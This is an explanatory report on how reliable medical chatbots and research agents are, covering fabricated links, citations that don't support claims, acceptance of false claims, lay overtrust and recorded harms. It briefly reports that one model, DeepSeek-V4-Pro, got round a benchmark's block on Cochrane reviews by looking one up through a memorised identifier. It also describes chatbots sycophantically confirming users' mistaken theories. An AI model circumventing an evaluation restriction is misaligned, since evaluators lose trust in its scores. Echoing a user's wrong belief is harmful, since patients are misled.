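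Tiller and colleagues reported a worse result in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They put 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to five chatbots. Half of the answers were problematic (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*), and 20% of all answers were "highly" problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. This definition covers invented facts as well as other faults, such as giving equal weight to science and pseudoscience.

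The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate. Tiller's team ran the test in February 2025, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022. These models were old by the time the study came out, so it is poor evidence about the chatbots people were using then.

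*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (November 2026) tested newer models on questions about a wrist injury. The researchers judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful, but eight (18%) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the eight, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. However, each chatbot answered only 11 questions, and one that makes mistakes in 20% of its answers on average would still have about a 9% chance of making none in 11.

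Chatbots have probably become more accurate since 2024, but these three studies can't show by how much, because an ordinary question about a wrist is much easier to answer well than a trick question about stem cells.

### Links to pages that never existed

Invented references were among the first LLM errors that medical researchers measured. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023), the researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and looked up all 115 references in databases such as Medline. Many of the cited articles did not exist.

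Newer chatbots still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, from August 2026, found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful to someone who wants to read more but can't mislead them as a fabricated reference can. In Tiller's study, the chatbots returned about 81% of the references the researchers asked for, with a median completeness score of 40%, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. None produced a fully accurate list.

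Web search should solve this problem, because an agent that has opened a page can copy its address. To test this, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked every link in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions on subjects such as finance, science and technology. If a link was dead, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, which would show that the link had once worked. If they found no copy, they counted the link as hallucinated.

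| System | Links per question | Dead links | Dead links with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of all links. On average, Gemini's research agent gave about 15 apparently invented links per report, and OpenAI's gave one or two. Some of these pages may have existed, because the archive doesn't have a copy of every page.

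According to the paper's abstract, research agents invent links more often than chatbots with search. Pooled across products, the rates were 10.7% for the agents and 4.8% for the chatbots. But the paper covered only two agents, and nearly three-quarters of their links came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the average chatbot with search. The two agents' rates therefore differed more from each other than the pooled rates for agents and chatbots did.

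A second test used questions from experts in 32 fields, and the models did relatively poorly in medicine. In their medical answers, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures include links to pages that once existed.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch wrote a short program that tests links, then let the models run it on their own answers and replace any that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checks but kept proposing links that had already failed.

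### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can link to a real article that doesn't support the claim. *Med-V1* (2026) measured how often this happened when GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 40 medical questions under several sets of citation instructions. The researchers excluded citations that matched no real article, then used a language model trained for the task to judge the rest. When the models cited articles by DOI, the string of characters that identifies a publication, more than 80% of GPT-4o's citations and 47.5% of GPT-5's failed to support the claim.

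This is one of the better comparisons between model generations because both models answered the same questions. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, but nearly half of its citations still didn't support what it wrote. DOIs may be a particularly hard format for GPT-4o because one wrong digit can lead to a different real article. GPT-5's rate with DOIs was about the same as with formats without identifiers.

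*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) examined whole conclusions instead of single citations. The study used more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather all the studies on a clinical question and weigh them. Each agent searched the web for evidence and wrote a conclusion. Software then split the agent's and the experts' conclusions into single facts and compared them.

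The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, reduced according to the share that the review contradicts. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the agent included. Suppose an agent writes ten facts, and the review supports five, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other four. Its precision is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. If it included one of the experts' four main facts, its recall is 0.25. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 0.32 in this example.

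The highest-scoring agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337, about the same as in this invented example. Jung's team had blocked the agents from the Cochrane reviews so that they had to work out the answers instead of copying them. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bypassed the block by using a memorised identifier to look up a review in another database. Consumer tools, including Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, had no such restriction and scored between 0.361 and 0.522. Their conclusions were often incomplete and sometimes contradictory, although the right answer was available online.

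An agent can get a low F1 even when most of what it wrote is true. In the example, the four facts missing from the review could all be true. A short answer also loses points for what it leaves out. The experts who checked the scoring agreed with each other on only 69% of the precision labels. Cochrane questions also tend to be about whether a treatment works, not what could be causing a rash. The study shows that agents don't reliably reach the conclusions that experts do, but it doesn't measure how often they would mislead a parent.

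### False claims from a document or a user

An LLM can also pick up an error from the material it reads. Omar and colleagues tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026. They gave 20 LLMs 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the material, which included hospital discharge notes with false advice added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios.

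In one study, language models accepted false medical claims in about 32% of cases overall and almost 47% of cases when the claim was in a discharge note, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. They accepted claims in social media posts less often. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in a statement that current systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default" (Reuters, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026). Larger models usually accepted fewer false claims, though *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* notes some exceptions.

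A research agent reads dozens of pages that nobody has checked for it. If it judges them partly by how medical they sound, it could accept a clinic's sales page for an unproven treatment as evidence. Trusting a discharge note more than a Reddit post is still reasonable, and usually gives a better answer.

Models can explain an invented disease as if it were real, whereas INTERNIST-1 would have had no entry for it. In a 2025 study, researchers wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. The chatbots often explained the invented term with confidence, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, but a one-line warning in the prompt made this much less common. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, put the rate of this type of error at 50% to 82%, depending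 on the model and the safeguard. They also cite a test with 10,932 questions in which accuracy fell from 71% to 38% when the question contained a plausible falsehood.

The false claim may also be the user's own theory. Suppose the parent of the feverish four-year-old writes, "I'm sure it's just a virus, but how long will the rash last?" A good doctor would question whether it is a virus before discussing the rash. A chatbot may accept the theory and answer only the question. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this sycophantic behaviour in *When helpfulness backfires* and warn that it can produce false medical information. Making a model warmer may add to the problem. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which warmer models made more errors and were more likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief, especially if the user was upset.

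A diagnosis suggested by the user can strongly influence a model's answer. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 was far more likely to list a doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them first. Some of those doctors were right, so agreeing with them wasn't always a mistake. ChatGPT Health was less easily swayed in the Mount Sinai triage test, usually keeping to its advice even when somebody had played down the symptoms. Neither test involved a research agent. An agent could do better, because its searches may turn up evidence against the user's theory, or worse, if it searches only for phrases that assume the theory is right, such as "viral rash duration".

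### Forty claims in one report

Even with a low error rate per claim, most long reports can contain an error. Suppose a research agent writes the parent a report with 40 factual claims, and each claim has a 95% chance of being supported by its source. On average, two claims will be unsupported. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are supported is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At 99% per claim, it would be about 67%.

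Errors in a real report are probably not independent. If an agent misreads a page about Kawasaki disease, every claim it takes from that page may be wrong. An early mistake can also misdirect later searches. An agent that settles on scarlet fever after its first search will look for more pages about scarlet fever and then write accurate sentences about the wrong illness.

Suppose the 40 claims come from eight pages, five from each, and the agent gets all five claims right on 95% of pages and all five wrong on the other 5%. The average is still two unsupported claims per report. But the chance of a report with no errors rises to 66%, and the flawed reports get worse, with about six errors each. When errors cluster this way, spot checks are also less reliable, because a reader who checks a few claims from one good page learns little about the other pages.

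The 95% is an assumption, and *Med-V1* suggests it may be too high for some models. But many unsupported claims are harmless, and an error count gives them the same weight as harmful ones. A parent doesn't need to worry if a report gives the wrong year for the discovery of Kawasaki disease, but a wrong statement about how soon the child needs treatment could be dangerous.

### What a citation does for a lay reader

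A doctor can check a claim by opening the cited study, seeing how many patients it covered, and deciding whether they resemble hers. A parent can check that the link works, that the page belongs to a hospital or health service, and that it contains something like the claim. But a parent will find it much harder to tell whether a study of adults applies to a four-year-old, or whether other studies disagree. Many readers treat a citation mainly as a sign that the claim has support, whether or not they open it.

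Checking a few links is also a weak test. Gemini's research agent had a high rate of invented links, but someone who opened three at random would still have had only about a one in three chance of finding one. With OpenAI's agent, the chance would have been one in ten. Most people who checked would see three working links and trust the rest of the report more.

Link-checking software removes dead links, the citation errors that a lay reader can most easily notice. This is an improvement, but a parent who clicks on a dead link at least gets a hint that the report is unreliable. The remaining citation errors are links to real pages that don't support the claim, and finding those takes careful reading and sometimes medical knowledge.

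### Uploaded records and test results

Uploading medical records gives the software facts that the patient might never think to mention. At two hospitals, Chen and colleagues' rare-disease model, RaDaR, did about twice as well with full hospital notes as with a list of standard terms. At a third, its accuracy was 84% with the notes and 56% with the terms. A patient with a folder of old letters may get a much better answer by uploading them than by summarising them.

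The software then has to read the records correctly. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, published in May 2026, tested how well several models explain scan reports to patients. When explaining terms, all of them gave fully accurate answers over 97% of the time. They did less well on questions that the researchers classed as "diagnostic confidence". There, 31.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers were ambiguous or incomplete, and 6.2% were inaccurate or contained clinically significant errors, while 92% of Grok's answers were fully accurate.

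GPT-4o mini's most common errors were leaving things out and misinterpreting the report. If a radiologist writes that a spot on the lung is probably harmless but needs another scan in three months, a patient who is told only that the spot is probably harmless may never book the scan. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health sometimes treated a normal potassium level as reassuring in a patient with ketoacidosis, who needed emergency care.

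Records can also be wrong. An old letter may list a penicillin allergy that a specialist has since ruled out, or someone may have copied a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one. Omar's results suggest that models are especially likely to accept such errors because they appear in a doctor's words. Patients sometimes know about an error, but they can correct it only if they notice that the model's answer depends on it.

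### What searching improves

Searching does reduce some errors. A model without search has no access to last month's drug warnings and has to reconstruct its references from memory. *DEEPMED* (2026) describes a medical research agent that outperformed its underlying model across seven sets of test questions. On questions that both answered correctly, another LLM judged the agent's evidence to be more complete and reliable in the great majority of cases. Better evidence makes a correct answer more useful, but an LLM judge may favor longer evidence, and the comparison leaves out the questions that the agent got wrong.

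A research agent can do worse when it searches more. *DEEPMED* added a penalty for extra search steps and a monitor to stop its agent from collecting too much evidence, because irrelevant results were interfering with the agent's work.

Rare diseases are a promising use for this kind of software because few doctors have seen any particular one, and patients wait about six years on average for a diagnosis. RaDaR doesn't search the web, but it writes out its reasoning in an order a doctor would recognise. It summarises the main findings, lists the diseases that could explain them, and weighs each one. QMR showed users a ranking based on hand-set numbers, whereas RaDaR's users can read why the model ranked one disease above another and may spot a finding it misinterpreted.

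Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients who had seen doctors several times before anyone suspected the right disease. In 61% of cases, RaDaR's list of up to ten diseases included the right one at an earlier visit than the one where doctors first recorded suspecting it. The average lead was just under two months. The doctors may have suspected the disease before they recorded it, and they would also have had to test for the other diseases on the list.

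RaDaR was also more accurate than DeepRare, an agent system for rare diseases, by 21 to 35 percentage points at three hospitals. Chen's team built RaDaR, so the comparison isn't independent, but their explanation is plausible. DeepRare works from standard terms for the patient's symptoms, and some of these terms were wrong or left out an important detail, so even careful work by the agent started from a flawed description of the patient.

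## Are patients more easily misled than doctors?

Patients are probably more easily misled than doctors, but nobody has measured by how much. In the largest comparison, wrong advice from an AI system lowered lay people's accuracy by up to 21 percentage points and left doctors' accuracy almost unchanged. But the doctors had a much harder task and got few answers right even without the wrong advice, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. Lay people also fail to use a lot of good advice. Both problems occur mainly because lay people often can't tell when the advice is right.

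### Moles, melanomas and four kinds of advice

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, but the data are from 2024. In one experiment, 623 adults without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Half of the photographs showed melanoma. Participants had first read a short guide to the warning signs, such as an irregular border.

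An image-recognition model supplied a diagnosis for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that everybody received ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones. They randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of advice:

- the model's diagnosis and confidence score, with no explanation;
- the diagnosis with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model most;
- the diagnosis with three similar photographs that had the same diagnosis;
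- the diagnosis with a short list of reasons, written by OpenAI's GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images.

On average, advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
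| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Reports of the study usually give the bottom row as "13%" and "21%", which could mean percentage points or relative changes. They are percentage points, since the four overall changes average 6.1, which is the difference between 69.7 and 75.8. The relative increase would be nearly 9%.

Wrong advice clearly hurt, but the evidence that an LLM explanation makes it worse is weaker. People who read an explanation lost about six points more from wrong advice than people who saw only the diagnosis, and they gained more from right advice, but either difference could be due to chance. Only the gap between the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice was significantly wider with LLM explanations.

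In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians each saw 12 photographs from a set covering 34 skin conditions, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without advice, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The bare diagnosis seemed to help them most and the LLM explanation least, though this too could be chance. When the AI was wrong, advice changed their accuracy by at most two points.

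### How much did the doctors have to lose?

The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't fall by 21 points. About half of them answered before they saw the advice, and each saw two or three wrong diagnoses. If they did as well on those photographs as on the rest, they had only about 20 right answers in total. Changing a third of these to wrong answers would have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by just four points.

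Accuracy also doesn't measure some of the influence of bad advice. If a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another that the AI suggested, the AI has misled them, but their accuracy score stays the same.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which makes for a fairer comparison. They classed anyone who was never right when the AI was wrong as "deferential". After adjustment for age and other differences, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points larger among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This supports the idea that experience protects people, as in the mammography studies. But the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill, because a student who ignored the AI completely and couldn't recognise the diseases would also count as deferential.

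The same problem affects a finding about lay people. Those classed as deferential were right 65.8% of the time without help, compared with 72.5% for the others. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu concludes that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. That may be true, but less skilled people would be more likely to answer wrongly both times the AI erred, even if nobody had deferred to it.

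It is better to compare lay people with professionals by the share of their right answers they gave up when the AI was wrong. Lay people started at about 70% correct, so a fall of 21 points means that those given LLM explanations gave up roughly 30% of their right answers. The GPs and dermatology doctors in earlier studies gave up about a third. The tasks were very different, and the lay share would be higher if the photographs the AI got wrong were also harder for people (42% if they started at 50%). Still, lay people did not believe everything the AI told them, and on this measure they look no more gullible than some doctors.

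### When the explanation becomes the evidence

There is good reason to expect patients to be more easily misled than doctors, even if the size of the difference is uncertain. A physician who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and disagree, and she knows that some harmless moles have irregular borders. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that for a novice, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

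One photograph showed an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma. GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Participants knew from the guide that asymmetry was a bad sign, but they had little practice judging how much was too much. A slightly lopsided mole looks more lopsided once somebody has pointed it out. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely cited a sign that was absent, but they often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

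These explanations gave almost no evidence about whether the diagnosis was right. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and told it to list only supporting reasons it was certain of and add nothing else, so it had no opportunity to disagree. If the image model had called the same mole harmless, GPT-4V would presumably have listed reasons for that. A reader who treats three reasons as three pieces of evidence is counting the same diagnosis three times.

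Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the LLM's explanation was poor, lay people still improved more with that explanation than with a heat map or similar photographs. When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had LLM explanations.

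An ordinary chatbot might mislead people less than GPT-4V's one-sided justifications did, because it can mention alternatives, express doubt and answer questions. GPT-4V is also well out of date. But newer models write at least as fluently, and a user who asks "why do you think it's a virus?" is asking for the same kind of justification.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

About half of the participants in each experiment saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. This could cause anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. Final accuracy was nearly the same in either order for both lay people and physicians. The share of participants who were deferential was about 8 percentage points higher among lay people who saw the AI's diagnosis first, and 19 points higher among physicians who saw an LLM explanation first, but neither difference was statistically significant.

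Columbia DBMI describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's answer first. The published paper's abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the data better. Seeing a good answer early can also help, as it seemed to in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Many patients can't form their own diagnosis first, because they ask a chatbot when they have no idea what is wrong.

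### How often must the AI be right?

The two lay figures for LLM explanations give a break-even point, the share of AI answers that must be right for the advice to help on balance. If that share is *p*, the gains and losses cancel out when:

*p* × 13.4 = (1 − *p*) × 21.1

So *p* is 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or 61%. An AI that is right less than 61% of the time would make lay people less accurate on average. The model in the experiment was right 83% of the time, which is why people gained overall.

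The same calculation for the diagnosis without an explanation gives 63%, so LLM explanations barely moved the break-even point. They strengthened the effect of both correct and incorrect advice. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so they were worth adding if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. But mistaking a mole for melanoma usually leads to an unnecessary appointment, while missing a melanoma can be fatal. If each right answer the AI changed to a wrong one did ten times as much harm as each wrong answer it corrected did good, the break-even point would rise to 94%, and the AI in this experiment would fall well short of it.

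Advice made lay people better at recognising harmless moles, raising their accuracy by 11 points, but they missed about as many melanomas as before. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could be chance. False alarms are worth preventing, but they are less serious than missed melanomas.

The break-even point also depends on how often people are right without the AI. If they are right 70% of the time, good advice can raise their accuracy by at most 30 points, while bad advice can lower it by up to 70. This helps explain why the loss in the experiment was larger than the gain, even though people were more likely to follow the AI when it was right. Somebody who starts with no idea has little to lose, so a less accurate AI could still help them. If people check a more accurate AI less, its wrong advice will lower their accuracy by more than the 21 points lost in the experiment.

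### Trusting answers that doctors rated poorly

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested written answers instead of images. *NEJM AI* published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and 44% counted as inaccurate.

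The study included about 300 people in three experiments, but only one experiment, with 98 people, tested whether they could tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. In another experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them:

| Answer written by | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
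|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, inaccurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers. The doctors' answers were often hurried and ungrammatical, and participants found them harder to understand, which may be one reason.

"Inaccurate" is also a strong word for some of these answers, since the group included one that three physicians rated "maybe" accurate and the fourth rated accurate. The physicians knew that an AI had written the answers, which the study itself suggests affected their ratings. Three of them rated the AI's answers much less accurate than the doctors', but six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference. Some of the answers that participants "overtrusted" may have been acceptable.

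Few people now use a model as weak as GPT-3. Newer models give fewer bad answers, but nothing in the study suggests that lay people would recognise the bad ones that remain.

### When the AI agrees

In the skin experiment, the AI's opinion mattered most when it contradicted the participant. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied whether the AI agreed with the participant. They gave 81 people eight short cases each, with three possible diagnoses to choose from. After each choice, participants heard a recorded "AI" recommendation that the researchers had written in advance.

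Participants changed their diagnosis in 46% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 1% of those where it agreed. The 1% is unsurprising, because people who have just been told they are right have no reason to change. The researchers didn't score the diagnoses for accuracy, so the 46% can't show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little, which depends on how often the AI was right. The participants were also mostly under 35, and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts.

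When the AI agreed with people's diagnoses, their confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. When it disagreed and they kept their diagnosis anyway, their confidence fell by only about a third of a point. Whether the recording sounded human or robotic made no detectable difference. With a real chatbot, the confidence gained from agreement may be undeserved, because the chatbot may only be echoing the user's own theory.

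### Too much trust and too little use

All this seems to conflict with the Oxford trial, in which users passed over about half of the chatbots' correct suggestions. Part of the explanation is that participants in the skin experiment got one firm diagnosis and chose between two options, whereas the Oxford users had to notice and remember the right suggestion among several in a long conversation.

But the same person can also make both mistakes for the same reason. Suppose 100 people each have a theory about their symptoms, and 50 of them are right. A chatbot gives each of them one diagnosis and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the person is. It will then correctly contradict 40 people and wrongly contradict 10. When both are wrong, assume that the person stays wrong. The result depends on how people respond to disagreement:

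| People switch to the chatbot's answer | Correct advice not used | Right answers given up | People right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Half of the time | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| Always | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Only when the chatbot is right | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Suppose a chatbot gives people 40 good suggestions and 10 bad ones. If they switch to its answer half of the time, whether or not it is right, they will reject 20 good suggestions and accept five bad ones. A researcher who looks only at the bad advice will conclude that they trust the chatbot too much, and one who looks only at the good advice will conclude that they trust it too little. Making them more trusting or more sceptical reduces one error but increases the other. They can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

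With LLM explanations, the lay people in the skin experiment were only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong than if they had switched answers at random. They corrected about 45% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong, again assuming that they started with 70% correct on both sets of photographs.

As chatbots improve, ignoring good advice makes up a larger share of the errors. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time, people who switched half of the time would ignore about 24 good suggestions and give up only one right answer. That one answer, however, might be the parent's correct suspicion of Kawasaki disease.

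## What harm and what benefit have been recorded?

Hospitals have detected a rise in deaths after installing software because they knew how many patients they had treated and how many had died. Nobody has comparable figures for people who use chatbots at home. The evidence on home use is mostly individual cases and one small diary study. These show that a chatbot can help and can contribute to harm, but not which happens more often.

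### New kinds of error

Much of the best evidence on harm comes from computerized physician order entry (CPOE) systems, which doctors use to prescribe drugs and order tests. These systems often include decision support, such as drug alerts. Hospitals installed them to prevent mistakes, and some early studies reported that they cut medication errors by as much as 81%.

*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) describes 22 ways in which one teaching hospital's computerized ordering system made medication errors more likely. Ross Koppel and his colleagues looked for such problems between 2002 and 2004 by surveying 261 junior doctors, interviewing staff, and following doctors and nurses at work. They found, for example, that doctors mistook the pharmacy's stock list for dosing advice. If a pharmacy stocks a drug in 10 mg tablets, the screen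 may show "10 mg", and a doctor may take this for the usual dose even if most patients need 30 mg. The system also split a patient's drugs across several displays, so doctors couldn't easily see them all together.

Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that Koppel's team had studied it at only one hospital, which no longer used it. These objections are a good reason not to expect the same 22 problems elsewhere, but newer software can create others. A more serious limitation is that the team recorded risks staff had noticed and didn't count injured patients.

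### Deaths at a children's hospital

In *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, Han, Carcillo and Venkataraman (2005) compared deaths in the 13 months before their hospital installed a commercial order-entry system with deaths in the five months after. According to *Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*, 39 of 1,394 children (2.8%) died before the installation and 36 of 548 (6.6%) died after it. At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died.

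Those raw figures give an odds ratio of about 2.4. Adjusting for other factors linked to the risk of death raised it to 3.28, so those factors don't explain the higher death rate. A plausible cause is that entering an order took longer than writing it by hand, which could delay treatment for a critically ill child. But a before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the same time, and five months don't cover all the seasons.

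Another hospital then installed the same system in its paediatric intensive care unit. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in deaths over the next 13 months. The second hospital's leaders had first worked with the first hospital to learn what had gone wrong. They prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to obtain emergency drugs without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. The first hospital also traced the causes and reversed the rise in deaths, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*.

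At a third children's hospital, which had learned from the others, the death rate fell 20% over 18 months, according to Stanford Medicine (2010). The researchers estimated that this meant 36 fewer deaths. The confidence interval for the drop ran from 0.8% to 40%, and other improvements at the hospital may have contributed. The comparison period also went back to 2001, so some of the drop may have come from ordinary progress in medicine rather than the software.

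Results for other patients are mixed, but they don't suggest that order entry usually increases mortality. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* found no significant change in deaths among critically ill patients over 12. *Impact of commercial computerized provider order entry* (Prgomet, Li and Niazkhani, 2017) pooled studies of intensive care units and found 85% fewer prescribing errors and 12% lower mortality. Mortality fell much less than errors did, probably because most prescribing errors aren't fatal.

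In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, seven experts reviewed the first two hospitals' results and considered the studies almost impossible to compare because the designs and installations differed so much. So the same software may be dangerous in one hospital and safe in another. A chatbot's effects could likewise depend on who uses it and what other care they can get.

Han's team could detect the rise because the hospital had a list of everyone admitted, a record of who died, and the date when the software went live. When a family uses a chatbot at home for a sick child, no such record exists in one place. The company has the conversation but usually doesn't learn what happened to the child, and the hospital that later treats the child hasn't seen the conversation.

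### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-documented case of harm from a chatbot, though it isn't about diagnosis. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

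For three months, a man replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide he had bought online. A blood test showed far too much chloride, but some tests register bromide as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered during three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

The poisoning is in little doubt, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain. The man had read about the harms of salt and had decided on his own to eliminate chloride. He told his doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they thought the answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

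When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer noted that context mattered but contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable but doesn't prove it. Both models are long out of date, and the report includes no test of newer ones.

When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That response doesn't establish what ChatGPT wrote to the man. In court, a patient in his position would probably need a record of the conversation and evidence that he would not have taken bromide without it.

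### Delayed care

False reassurance is probably a more common danger than poisoning, but it is harder to document. Suppose a chatbot tells the parent of the feverish four-year-old that the rash is viral, and the parent waits two more days before going to hospital. If the child has Kawasaki disease, the hospital will record that treatment began late, but perhaps not that a chatbot was involved. Even if it does, the delay may be hard to attribute to the chatbot, because many parents wait two days without asking anyone.

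*More than Decision Support*, a four-week diary study of Chinese patients, warns of "misplaced calm", in which a chatbot's gentle explanation leads somebody to put off urgent care, but it doesn't describe a case where this happened. The study was poorly suited to finding people who stay away from doctors, because everyone in it had expected to visit one several times that month.

Two of the patients made decisions that could have gone wrong. One woman's chatbot told her that harmless changes may last a day or two, while those caused by disease last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. She concluded that hers were harmless. Another woman's doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day because otherwise there would be no bed, but she decided to think it over and discuss it with the chatbot and her family. The researchers don't report whether the first woman was right or whether waiting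 hurt the second, so neither case counts as a recorded harm.

### Safety bodies

ECRI, an American nonprofit organisation for patient safety, put chatbots at the top of its 2026 list of health technology hazards. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* includes examples of chatbots that suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. One chatbot approved placing a return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the body during electrical surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade, where it could have burned the patient.

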